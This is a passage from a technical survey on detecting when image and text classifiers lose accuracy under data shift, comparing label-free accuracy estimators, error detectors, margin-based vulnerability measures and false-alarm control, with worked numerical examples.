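For a model with two classes, ATC is close to MD3. Confidence then depends only on the observed margin, and a confidence of 0.70 corresponds to a margin of 0.85. ATC's estimated error rate is the share of inputs with margins below the cutoff, which is a margin density. Unlike MD3, ATC uses labelled data to choose the cutoff so that this density estimates the error rate. With more than two classes, the methods are less closely related because confidence also depends on the scores of the lower-ranked answers.

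Garg and colleagues also tested a version that replaces confidence with negative entropy, $\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. This score is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer and falls as the probability spreads over more answers.

### Why a threshold might carry over

ATC estimates how many answers are wrong, but doesn't identify which ones. In the example, the validation case at 0.91 is wrong but above the threshold, and the case at 0.58 is right but below it, so the two errors cancel out. On new data, the estimate is correct as long as wrong answers above the threshold are still as common as right answers below it.

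Garg and colleagues analyse a model with one reliable feature and one misleading shortcut, in which this balance can hold under a large shift. In a simplified version, suppose a classifier tells cows from camels by the animal's shape and by the background. The shape always supports the right answer, adding an amount spread evenly between 0 and 4 to the signed margin. A typical background, grass for cows and sand for camels, adds 1, and the opposite background subtracts 1.

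The classifier errs only when the background is misleading and the shape's strength is below 1. This happens in a quarter of the photographs with misleading backgrounds, so if 10% of the validation photographs have such backgrounds, the error rate is 2.5%. ATC then sets its threshold at an observed margin of 0.5. The only photographs below it are those with a misleading background and a shape strength between 0.5 and 1.5, which are also a quarter of the photographs with misleading backgrounds.

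| New photographs | True accuracy | ATC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% misleading backgrounds | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 60% misleading backgrounds | 85% | 85% |
| 60% misleading backgrounds, shape strength at most 1 | 40% | 70% |

When misleading backgrounds become more common, errors and small margins increase in the same proportion, so ATC remains exact. In Garg and colleagues' simulations of such a shift, average confidence and difference of confidences both gave wrong estimates.

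The last row adds something like fog, which weakens the evidence from the animal's shape. The model now misclassifies every photograph with a misleading background, but half of these wrong answers have margins above 0.5, so ATC counts them as correct. The correct answers with margins below 0.5 that used to offset them have disappeared. Garg and colleagues report the same kind of overestimate when they narrow the range of the reliable feature in their model.

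### Errors by type of shift

Whether real shifts preserve the balance is a question for experiments. Garg and colleagues compared estimated with true accuracy on image and text benchmarks, using labels from the new data only to score the estimates. The table shows the average distance between the two in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the validation data:

| Change in the data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC, confidence | ATC, entropy |
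|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected again or drawn as sketches | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images from later years and particular regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews by new reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Online comments that mention particular groups of people | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
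| Handwritten digits and house numbers from other collections | 14.8 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, familiar subtypes | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Non-living things, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 | 18.3 |

The last four rows come from BREEDS, a benchmark that merges ImageNet's categories into broader classes. For example, a model might learn the class "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on others. The rows for familiar subtypes include natural changes and corruptions, but only for subtypes that were in the training data.

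ATC beats both simpler estimates in every row. It also depends less on temperature scaling. Without that correction, average confidence had an error of 24.6 points on corrupted ImageNet photographs, while ATC with confidence had an error of 3.3 points.

The rows with new subtypes matter most for a monitor. If the estimate is typically off by 11 to 20 points, an operator who needs 80% accuracy can't tell from an estimate of 85% whether the model is good enough. New subtypes are also closer to a shock than blur or noise are, because the training data contain nothing like them.

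Fitting an estimator to other labelled shifts helps only partly. Garg and colleagues used labelled examples of shifts among familiar living things to fit a line that predicts true accuracy from difference of confidences, then applied it to new subtypes. The average error fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points in the same comparison without this fitting. The relation between confidence and accuracy was different for the new subtypes, so the line fitted to the familiar shifts gave wrong estimates for them.

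### Same inputs, different accuracy

Garg and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the full distributions of the labeled old data and the unlabeled new inputs couldn't, in general, work out a classifier's accuracy on the new data. They would also have to know $P(y \mid x)$ for the new data, the probability of each label given the input. Anyone who knows this already has the best possible predictor, since they can choose the most likely label for each input. In this sense, identifying the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as identifying the best predictor.

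To prove this for two classes, suppose two possible worlds have the same old data and the same new inputs, but on some of those inputs the answer "yes" is likelier in world A than in world B. A classifier that answers "no" on those inputs, and "yes" wherever "yes" is likelier in B, makes more errors in A than in B. Since the available data are the same, any method must return the same estimate for both worlds, and that estimate is wrong in at least one of them.

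Both worlds can be quite ordinary. Suppose a model at a clinic predicts influenza for every patient with a fever and for nobody else. At first, half of all patients have influenza, and fever occurs in 90% of them and in 30% of the others. The clinic then finds that the share of patients with a fever has risen from 60% to 84%. Here are three possible explanations, with numbers per 100 patients:

| Situation | Fever, influenza | Fever, no influenza | No fever, influenza | No fever, no influenza | Accuracy |
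|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 45 | 15 | 5 | 35 | 80% |
| Clinic gives priority to patients with fever | 63 | 21 | 2 | 14 | 77% |
| Influenza wave | 81 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 88% |
| New virus that causes fever | 21 | 63 | 2 | 14 | 35% |

The new appointment policy, which gives priority to feverish patients, is a covariate shift because the chance of influenza given a fever is still 75%. The influenza wave is a label shift because the illness causes fever as often as before. The new virus is a concept shift because it changes what a fever means. All three cases have the same inputs, 84 patients with a fever and 16 without, so the model gives the same answers with the same margins. If its confidence matches the original data, at 75% for patients with a fever and 87.5% for the rest, its average confidence is 77%. That equals its accuracy under the new appointment policy, but is 11 points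 too low for the influenza wave and 42 points too high for the new virus.

An operator who knows the type of shift can calculate a model's accuracy from unlabelled data. Under covariate shift, the operator can reweight the model's errors on the old data by how much more common each kind of input has become, provided that every kind of new input also occurs in the old data. Under label shift, the operator can reweight them by how much more common each correct answer has become. But an example by Garg and colleagues shows that a method that is correct for one of these shifts gives the wrong accuracy for the other.

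Monitoring for shocks is still useful despite the theorem, because the clinic can detect that fevers have become more common and investigate why. But it can't treat an estimate of 77% as an all-clear, because the estimate depends on an assumption about the type of shift, and nobody knows a shock's type in advance. A few labels can help distinguish the possible causes, which unlabelled patients can't do, however many there are. Among 20 patients with a fever, a laboratory test would find influenza in about 15 under the new appointment policy, 19 in an influenza wave and 5 with the new virus.

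The theorem covers arbitrary classifiers and arbitrary shifts, so it does not imply that estimates usually fail. ATC's small errors on corrupted photographs show that many shifts preserve enough of the old relation between confidence and accuracy for good estimates. But the theorem does mean that good results on one set of shifts do not prove that a method will work on another.

### Anchors in logit space

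Later methods extract more information from the model's outputs, but each also relies on its own assumption. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) object in *ALSA* that ATC uses one threshold for all classes, although a model may be reliable at 70% confidence for one class and unreliable at 90% for another. They also note that softmax discards information, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

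Their method, Anchors in Logit Space for Accuracy estimation (ALSA), treats the logits for each input as a point in space and learns which regions contain right answers. It places a set of reference points, the anchors, among the validation examples. Each anchor $j$ has a position $a_j$, a positive or negative peak $p_j$ and a rate of decay $v_j$. For an input with logits $z$, ALSA adds up the anchors' influences:

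$$I(z) = \sum_j p_j\, e^{-v_j^2\, d(z, a_j)^2}$$

A sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-I})$, turns the sum $I$ into a probability that the answer is right. A sum of 2, for example, gives 88%. ALSA adjusts the anchors until these probabilities fit the validation labels, then estimates accuracy by averaging the probabilities for the new inputs. If an input is too far from every anchor, ALSA assigns it the accuracy of a random guess.

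The distance $d$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the direction of the logit vector but not on its length. Logits of 3, 2 and 0 therefore get the same probability as logits of 6, 4 and 0. Temperature scaling does not affect ALSA for this reason, but the method also cannot detect a change in the margin when all logits grow or shrink by the same factor.

Liu and colleagues compared average errors, again in percentage points:

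| New data | Difference of confidences | ATC | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, collected again (CIFAR-10.1) | 4.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Corrupted photographs, ten classes | 6.4 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Corrupted photographs, hundred classes | 7.8 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet photographs, collected again | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Product reviews by new reviewers | 2.2 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Digits on photographic backgrounds | 13.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
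| Office objects from other image sources | 34.5 | 41.6 | 7.8 |
| Research papers in a citation network, 2015–2020 | 3.7 | 25.3 | 1.3 |

ALSA avoids ATC's worst failures, but ATC remains better on corrupted photographs and on the ImageNet set. The comparison also favours ALSA because Liu and colleagues deliberately made the classes in several training sets unequal, with a hundred times as many examples of the most common digit as of the rarest, and ALSA's ability to treat classes differently is most useful there. In their experiments, ATC's error on product reviews was 5.9 points, but it varied widely between three training runs, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Garg and colleagues had earlier found an error of 1.6 points using the same benchmark and type of model.

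ALSA assumes that the relation between logits and right answers is the same on new data as on the validation data. At the clinic, this assumption would hold for the new appointment policy but not for the new virus. ALSA tended to overestimate accuracy under the most extreme image corruptions.

On the citation network, ATC's accuracy estimates for one type of model were wrong by 19.8 points on average, but their correlation with true accuracy was 0.95. An operator could have used changes in the estimates as a warning, even though the estimates were too far off to use as measures of accuracy.

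### Confidence and dispersity

A model can be confident even when its predictions as a whole are obviously wrong. If a classifier of 200 bird species assigns nearly every new photograph to the same three species, something has probably failed, however high its confidence. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu et al., 2025) therefore combines confidence with dispersity, a measure of how evenly predictions are spread across the classes.

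Their best measure starts from a table $P$ of the model's probabilities, with a row for each of $n$ inputs and a column for each of $k$ classes. The nuclear norm of $P$, written $\|P\|_*$, is the sum of its singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in independent directions. Deng and colleagues divide it by its largest possible value:

$$\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\; n}}$$

With 100 inputs and two classes, the result is 1 if the model assigns 50 inputs to each class with full confidence. If it assigns all 100 to one class with full confidence, the result is 0.71, although average confidence is still 100%. If it gives each class a probability of 50% for every input, the result is 0.5.

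Deng and colleagues measured how well a straight line fitted the relationship between each score and accuracy across a range of test sets. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for. Across all their image experiments, $R^2$ averaged 0.98 for the nuclear norm, 0.89 for ATC and 0.87 for difference of confidences. The gap was widest where ATC did badly, as it did for ConvNeXt, an image network, on corrupted ImageNet photographs (0.41, against 0.97 for the nuclear norm). ATC was slightly ahead, with 0.985 against 0.975, on a set of corruptions that imitate depth and camera movement.

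These figures can't be compared directly with those for ATC or ALSA because they are not estimation errors. A nuclear norm of 0.8 does not mean 80% accuracy, so an operator has to convert it using a line fitted to labelled test sets, some on which the model does well and others on which it does badly. Artificially corrupted copies of the validation images can serve as these test sets, and in several experiments real data sets also lay close to a line fitted this way.

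Dispersity also assumes that the right answers are spread fairly evenly across classes. When Deng and colleagues made the rarest class less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one, the combined measures became less reliable, while average confidence and difference of confidences did not. In an influenza wave, a model should give most patients the same answer, so low dispersity would falsely suggest failure. The method also assumes that the new data contain only classes the model was trained on.

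### A bound from disagreement

None of these estimates comes with a bound on its error. Rosenfeld and Garg proposed one in 2023, based on disagreement between classifiers. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on old data and disagree with it on as much of the new data as possible. If the critic can disagree on many new inputs while matching the model on the old ones, the old data do little to determine the right answers for the new inputs.

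Suppose the model's error rate on old data is 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old inputs and 25% of new ones. The upper bound on the error rate for new data is 10% + (25% − 2%) = 33%, plus an allowance for sampling. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and a permitted 1% chance that the bound fails, the allowance is 3.4 points, so accuracy on new data should be at least 63.6%.

Mishra and Liu (2025) found this bound needlessly pessimistic when old and new inputs overlap. In the overlap, the training objective pushes the critic to agree on old inputs and disagree on similar new ones. Their method, Overlap-aware Disagreement Discrepancy (ODD), trains another classifier to tell new inputs from old and gives less weight to disagreement on new inputs that look old, so the critic disagrees mainly on unfamiliar inputs.

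The bound holds only under several assumptions. The correct labelling rule must be the same for old and new data, which excludes concept shift. The model must do no worse on the new data than on the old where the two overlap. Outside the overlap, the model must disagree with the critic at least as often as it disagrees with the correct labels.

Mishra and Liu compared the methods on the same benchmarks, most of which use images. In the table, coverage is the share of cases in which the estimated accuracy was no higher than the true accuracy. The figures for both bounds come from critics trained on logits.

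| Method | Average error | Coverage | Average overestimate, when too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% | 11.9 points |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 points | 16% | 12.3 points |
| ATC, entropy | 6.6 points | 29% | 8.2 points |
| Rosenfeld and Garg's bound | 15.3 points | 99% | 1.7 points |
| ODD | 11.9 points | 93% | 2.9 points |

ATC was closest on average, but it overestimated accuracy in 71% of cases, compared with about half if its errors had fallen equally in both directions. Overestimates are the worse error for a safety monitor because they delay the alarm. ODD overestimated accuracy in only 7% of cases, though that is still more than the 1% its formula permits when its assumptions hold.

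These results exclude models trained to represent old and new data similarly, a common way to adapt a model to new conditions. For those models, ODD's coverage dropped to 73%. The training increases the apparent overlap between old and new data even where the model's answers are wrong, so ODD discounts disagreement that it should count. This kind of repair can therefore make the monitor used to check it less reliable.

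### Present accuracy and future accuracy

All of these methods estimate accuracy on a batch of inputs the model has already received, and none forecasts accuracy on the next batch. In the citation network, for example, Liu and colleagues estimated accuracy for papers from each year between 2015 and 2020, but did not use one year's papers to predict the next year's accuracy.

When labels arrive late, such an estimate can reveal a drop in accuracy sooner than they do, but only after the drop has happened. To get a warning before accuracy becomes unacceptable, the operator has to set the alarm above the lowest acceptable level, and accuracy has to decline slowly. Suppose accuracy starts at 90% and falls by one point a week, the lowest acceptable level is 80%, and the alarm goes off when the estimate reaches 85%. A perfect estimate gives five weeks' notice. An estimate that is 8.2 points too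 high, the average for ATC's overestimates in the comparison by Mishra and Liu, reaches 85% only when true accuracy is 76.8%, about three weeks after the model has become unacceptable. A bound that is 12 points below the true accuracy starts at 78% and sets off the alarm on the first day. The operator could avoid both problems by tracking changes from the estimate's starting level, but only if its error stays the same as the data change.

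## Image classifiers that fail with wide margins

An operator can't tell from a batch's estimated accuracy which answers are wrong, so many image systems decide case by case. They accept an answer if its confidence exceeds a cutoff and send the remaining images to a person. A wrong answer with a wide margin is therefore accepted without human review.

The cutoff works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. AUROC measures how well a score separates the two. Recalibration hardly helps, because temperature scaling changes the confidences but barely changes their order. A better ranking needs information that confidence does not contain, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) explains why calibration alone cannot correct errors in the ranking.

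### Changes that leave confidence the same

The earlier layers of an image network turn a photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of them. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that confidence compresses all the features into a single number. A monitor that uses only confidence therefore cannot detect a change in the features that leaves this number the same.

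Suppose a two-class network has two features, $a$ and $b$, and its observed margin is the absolute value of $a$. In the training photographs, $b$ lay between −1 and 1. One new photograph has $a = 4$ and $b = 0$, and another has $a = 4$ and $b = 9$. Both get a margin of 4 and a confidence of 98.2%, although the second photograph's $b$ is far outside the training range.

The last layer in this example ignores $b$, but confidence can lose information even when the last layer uses every feature. For example, logits of 3, 2 and 0 give the top answer a confidence of 70.5%, and so do logits of 3, 1.43 and 1.43. Shin and Kim describe the general case for ViT-B/16, a common image network with 768 features. Near any given photograph, confidence changes fastest in one direction of the feature space, and small steps in the 767 perpendicular directions leave confidence the same, to a first approximation.

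This is a local result. The direction differs from one photograph to the next, and a large step in any direction may change the confidence. Only experiments can show whether the lost information has anything to do with errors.

### A second signal from the features

Shin and Kim tested many ways of measuring features and built the most useful one into a detector called CANARY. It requires no retraining of the network and works as follows:

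1. Take the features of the training images that the network classified correctly, find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and remove them. The rest is the residual, which has 256 dimensions for ViT-B/16.
2. Compare a new image's residual with those of training images from the class the network has chosen, and measure the distance to the 100th nearest.
3. Convert this distance into $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation images that lie farther away. Convert the confidence into a similar share, $s_m$, which is higher for more confident answers.
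4. Combine the two shares, using a weight $w$ chosen on ordinary validation images:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

Suppose two images get equally confident answers, with $s_m = 0.60$, and $w = 0.8$. The first image has a typical residual, with $s_r = 0.50$, so its score is −0.55. The second has an unusual residual, with $s_r = 0.02$, so its score is −1.19, the same as it would get with a typical residual and an $s_m$ of only 0.27.

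Step 1 discards the main directions because they mostly separate the classes, and confidence already contains that information. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of all training images raised the residual score's AUROC by 5.6 points when Shin and Kim used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence, which shows how much the two signals overlap.

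They tested CANARY on five networks under 77 conditions each: 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five strengths, ImageNet-A (natural photographs that mislead classifiers) and ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions). They also used ObjectNet, an independently collected set of photographs, as a further test. The table shows AUROC for confidence alone and the gains from CANARY:

| Network | Confidence, average of 77 conditions | Average gain | Gain on ImageNet-A | Gain on ImageNet-R | Gain on ObjectNet |
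|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.0008 | 0.0023 | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8389 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 | 0.0062 | 0.0018 |
| Swin-B | 0.8298 | 0.0079 | 0.0113 | 0.0191 | 0.0146 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.0045 | 0.0135 | 0.0146 | 0.0077 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.0088 | 0.0156 | 0.0280 | 0.0174 |

CANARY did at least as well as confidence in 382 of the 385 conditions, measured by the error rate among accepted answers as the cutoff varies. Measured by AUROC, it did so in 379, and the largest loss was 0.0002. These results are reassuring for an added signal, but 375 of the conditions are artificial corruptions and only ten are natural shifts.

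The gains are small. In the table's best case, EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R, confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one in about 81 of 100 pairs, and CANARY does so in about 84. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, AUROC rises from 0.554 to 0.556, both close to chance. An operator can roughly predict how much CANARY will help, because the gains were largest for networks whose confidence ranked errors poorly on ordinary validation images. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training followed the same pattern. The version with the better confidence ranking gained 0.08 points on average, and the other gained 0.42.

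The rival detector fDBD, which uses distances to the decision boundaries in feature space, beat CANARY on ImageNet-R for all five networks. In other conditions it scored as much as 0.066 below confidence. It would be a good choice if the operator knew that drawings were coming, but risky if the kind of shift was unknown.

Shin and Kim chose the weight for each network without using any shifted images. But they argued for comparing an image with its predicted class partly because comparing it with all training images did worse on ImageNet-A, so that benchmark is not fully independent of the design. ObjectNet is the cleaner test, and the gains there ranged from zero to 0.0174.

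CANARY also misses an image whose features are typical of the wrong class. If a dog's features fully match those of the wolves in the training set, the classifier's confidence is high and the image's residual is ordinary.

### Answers that survive small changes

Another way to look for fragile answers is to alter the image slightly and run the network again. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) make six copies of each image and apply a different change to each: a two-degree rotation, brightening, added noise, higher contrast, blurring, or file compression. Their consistency score averages two numbers: the share of copies that keep the original answer, and one minus the average change in confidence. If five of the six copies keep the answer and confidence changes by 0.10 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.87.

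On unshifted images, the score was worse than confidence. Its AUROC averaged 0.819 for convolutional networks with a newly trained last layer, compared with 0.876 for confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computing time. Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. If a copy gets a different answer, the observed margin $\gamma$ of the original image satisfies

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

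where $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the distance that the logits have moved. With a margin of 1, for example, the logits have to move by at least 0.71. That is just enough if "cat" loses 0.5 and "fox" gains 0.5.

The original image already provides the margin, so the copies add information only if the logits of wrong answers move farther than those of right answers with the same margin. On unshifted images, the logits of wrong answers hardly moved farther. Among answers with similar margins, how far the logits moved predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515.

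Wrong answers can also be stable. On a set of retinal scans, a ResNet-18 was right 62.9% of the time but gave the same answer on altered copies of the scans 91.3% of the time. Healthy eyes made up 47% of the training scans but only a quarter of the test scans, and correcting for this label shift closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

The inequality does give operators an easy check. They measure how far the six changes move the logits of some unlabelled images, multiply each image's largest distance by $\sqrt{2}$, and choose a cutoff above about 95% of the results. At most 5% of new images should then have a margin above the cutoff and still be classified differently after one of the six changes. The bound held in all 84 of Kalita and Singh's runs. However, it covers only whether an answer is stable, not whether it is correct, and it may fail if the new images differ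 from those used to set the cutoff.

Consistency was more useful where confidence was misleading, as in an adversarial attack, which changes an image slightly to cause an error. Kalita and Singh used projected gradient descent (PGD) and capped the change in each pixel at 2 of 255 brightness levels. Each step of PGD changes the pixels to make the right answer less likely, then trims any change that exceeds that cap.

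Consistency separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. A value below 0.5 means attacked images usually had higher confidence than clean ones, so a low-confidence alarm would have flagged the wrong group. Kalita and Singh had predicted before running the experiment that consistency would do better. They also found that an attacker who knows about the check can look for errors that survive the six alterations, although such attacks succeed much less often.

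Consistency also beat the margin on photographs with added noise, but not on families of shift that were absent from training. This is discouraging for anyone trying to detect shocks, which are unfamiliar by definition.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Before an attack, margins may show which images are most vulnerable. The relevant quantity is the input margin $d_{in}(x)$, the size of the smallest change to image $x$ that changes the model's answer. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks, while the observed margin $d_{out}(x)$ takes a single run. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model margin-consistent if both quantities put all images in the same order:

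$$d_{in}(x_1) \le d_{in}(x_2) \iff d_{out}(x_1) \le d_{out}(x_2)$$

Suppose two models have the same input margins on three images but different observed margins:

| Image | Smallest change that alters the answer | Observed margin, model A | Observed margin, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brightness levels | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 brightness levels | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 12 brightness levels | 2.8 | 1.2 |

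An attack limited to 8 levels can change the answers for images 1 and 2. Model A is margin-consistent, and a cutoff at 2 picks out exactly these two images. No cutoff works for model B, because any cutoff high enough to include image 2 also includes image 3. Ngnawé and colleagues prove more generally that observed margins can perfectly separate vulnerable images from safe ones at every attack size if and only if the model is margin-consistent.

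A smooth network is not necessarily margin-consistent. If its outputs can change at most $L$ times as fast as its input, then $d_{out} \le L\, d_{in}$, so an image with a wide observed margin must be far from the boundary. But an image with a narrow margin may also be far from the boundary, as image 3 is in model B.

The researchers tested networks trained to withstand attacks, mostly from a public collection called RobustBench. Ordinary networks are less suitable because nearly all of their answers are vulnerable. For each of 10,000 test images, the researchers estimated the input margin with an attack that searches for the nearest point on the boundary. They compared the two orderings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was strong for almost all the models and reached 0.86. If there were no ties, 0.86 means that about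 93% of image pairs were in the same order.

The correlation was weaker for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For them, a cutoff high enough to catch 95% of the vulnerable images also raised many false alarms. Both networks came from research on maximising margins during training, which may make margins less informative, but two networks are too few to establish this. Ngnawé and colleagues improved the ranking in such cases by training a small additional model that uses the features to predict the distance.

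Margin consistency describes an image before an attack. Once an attack has pushed the image well beyond the boundary, its observed margin can be wide again, which fits the AUROC of 0.37 for confidence in Kalita and Singh's test. The margin-consistency experiments measure how easily an attack could change the answers to ordinary test images, so they do not test warnings of an unfamiliar natural shift. Attackers can also manipulate uncertainty signals to hide errors while accuracy stays high, as Rabanser shows.

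### A margin's level and its rate of loss

A margin of 2 is less reassuring if a slightly stronger attack can remove all of it. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how attacks reduce margins in 42 pretrained image networks. They ran the PGD attack for 10 steps and then for 200, with the same limit on the total change to the image. The longer attack is stronger because it searches more thoroughly. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its right answers under the short attack but only 8.4% under the long one. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller network that learned its features without labels, lost only 2.0 percentage points more under the long attack than under the short one.

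To predict such collapses from the short attack alone, Huang and colleagues record four quantities for each correctly classified image:

- $M$, the signed margin between the right answer and its nearest competitor
- $L$, the largest drop in that margin that one step could cause if the margin fell in a straight line
- $D_1$, the actual drop after one step
- $D_k$, the largest drop found by the attack with $k$ steps

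They then divide the margin and the drops by $L$, which makes networks with different logit scales comparable:

$$\lambda = \frac{M}{L}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{L-D_1}{L}, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{D_k-D_1}{L}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the starting margin, $\kappa$ is the shortfall of the first step, and $\rho_k$, the drift, is the additional loss found by the later steps. The right answer stays ahead of this competitor if the remaining margin, $\lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho_k$, is positive.

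Suppose an image has these values in two networks:

| Quantity | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed margin before the attack, $M$ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Predicted drop, $L$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drop after 1 step, $D_1$ | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Drop after 10 steps, $D_{10}$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Margin left after 10 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drift, $\rho_{10}$ | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Both networks survive the short attack with the same margin. In network A, the first step caused nearly all of the drop in margin, so a longer attack may add little to it. In network B, most of the drop came from later steps, so further steps may well add more. If 200 steps increase the drop to 1.1 in A and 2.3 in B, only B misclassifies the image.

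The 42 networks showed a similar pattern. The further loss under the long attack had a rank correlation of +0.811 with the median drift, −0.020 with the median starting margin $\lambda$, and −0.006 with the share of right answers that survived the short attack. The 95% interval for the drift correlation is wide, from 0.42 to 0.95, because related networks behave alike.

An operator who can run the long attack on only some networks can use the drift to choose which ones. Of the 42 networks, 17 lost at least 20 percentage points. The 11 networks with the highest drift were all among these 17. Of the 11 with the highest survival rate, 5 were, about as many as a random choice would find.

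The near-zero correlation for survival may partly reflect a limit on later losses. A network that keeps only 5% of its right answers under the short attack can lose at most another five points, so the networks with the lowest survival can't have the largest later losses. But drift also had a correlation of 0.669 with the share of surviving answers that later failed, which low survival doesn't limit in this way.

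Warning time depends on both the size of a margin and how much it shrinks with each increase in pressure. In the earlier example of a slowly failing classifier, the same alarm gave weeks of notice or only days, depending on how fast the mean margin fell. The correlation of 0.811 suggests that a monitor should record how quickly margins shrink as conditions worsen, as well as how wide they are. It is not evidence of lead time, because the attacks increase search effort rather than time.

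A wide enough margin can still protect a network. Huang and colleagues took four networks trained to resist attacks and compared them with ordinary versions of the same designs. The resistant networks lost no further answers under the long attack, mainly because their starting margins exceeded those of the ordinary versions by 4 to 39 times the predicted drop $L$.

The same measurements can show why a repair works. Huang and colleagues retrained the Swin-B network in two ways. The first method reduced drift by 1.02 but lowered the starting margin by 0.60, and survival under a 50-step attack rose by 7.5 percentage points. The second reduced drift by only 0.54 but preserved the margin, and survival rose by 25.7 points.

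These measurements require labels and access to the network's internal calculations, so they are better suited to testing before deployment than to monitoring in use. The correlation was 0.882 in a separate group of 11 networks, and it remained high when the researchers used a different limit on pixel changes. But the short and long attacks were both PGD, so these tests did not cover other types of attack.

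### Predicting failure before deployment

Unforeseen-attack benchmarks, such as ImageNet-UA, are a harder test. They distort images in ways that go beyond small pixel changes and that designers are not supposed to have prepared for. They measure a classifier's accuracy, so testing early warnings would also require recording its margins as each distortion grew stronger. The CANARY experiments did not include attacks, which Shin and Kim leave to future work.

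Other researchers try to predict from ordinary data alone which networks will cope with new tasks. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and looked for properties that predicted how useful the networks' features would be for CIFAR-100, which has different classes. All the networks had at least 99% accuracy on their training images and 88% to 95% on test images.

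The best predictors were measures of the features' geometry. The images of one class form a cloud of points in feature space, and networks that compressed these clouds into fewer effective dimensions tended to do worse on the new classes. Such a network may have kept only the features that separate its original classes and discarded others that a new task needs. Across five network designs, the correlation between effective dimension and accuracy on the new classes ranged from 0.68 to 0.95.

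Chou and colleagues then applied these measures to 20 public network designs, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always had higher accuracy on ImageNet. The researchers predicted which set would do better on nine other collections, including flowers, cars and skin images. Predictions based on the geometric measures were right 73.02% of the time, while choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37.22% of the time, worse than chance.

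The two percentages may not cover the same comparisons. Twenty designs and nine collections make 180 comparisons, and 37.22% is 67 of them. No whole number out of 180 gives 73.02%, but 92 out of 126 does, and 14 designs across nine collections make 126 comparisons. The geometric measures may therefore have given a clear prediction for only some of the designs.

Still, this test held out more than the others did. The researchers chose the measures using small networks and one change of data set, then applied them to larger networks and nine new data sets. But they trained a new last layer on labelled examples from each new data set, so they measured how useful the features were for a new task. A deployed classifier keeps its old last layer when the images change, and these results don't show whether its answers will stay correct or whether its margins will shrink before it starts making mistakes.

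## Alarms with a controlled rate of false warnings

Margins go up and down by chance even when nothing is wrong with a model, so an operator needs a rule for how large a fall should raise an alarm. Requiring a larger fall avoids some unnecessary repairs but misses more real failures. It therefore helps to know in advance how often a rule will raise a false alarm.

### Repeated tests

Suppose an operator tests every week whether margins have fallen, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

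$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$$

MD3's threshold of two standard deviations has the same weakness, because the algorithm checks it after every input. Monitoring more quantities also adds false alarms. A hospital that runs a separate 5% test on each of 20 patient groups has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm per round, if the groups are independent.

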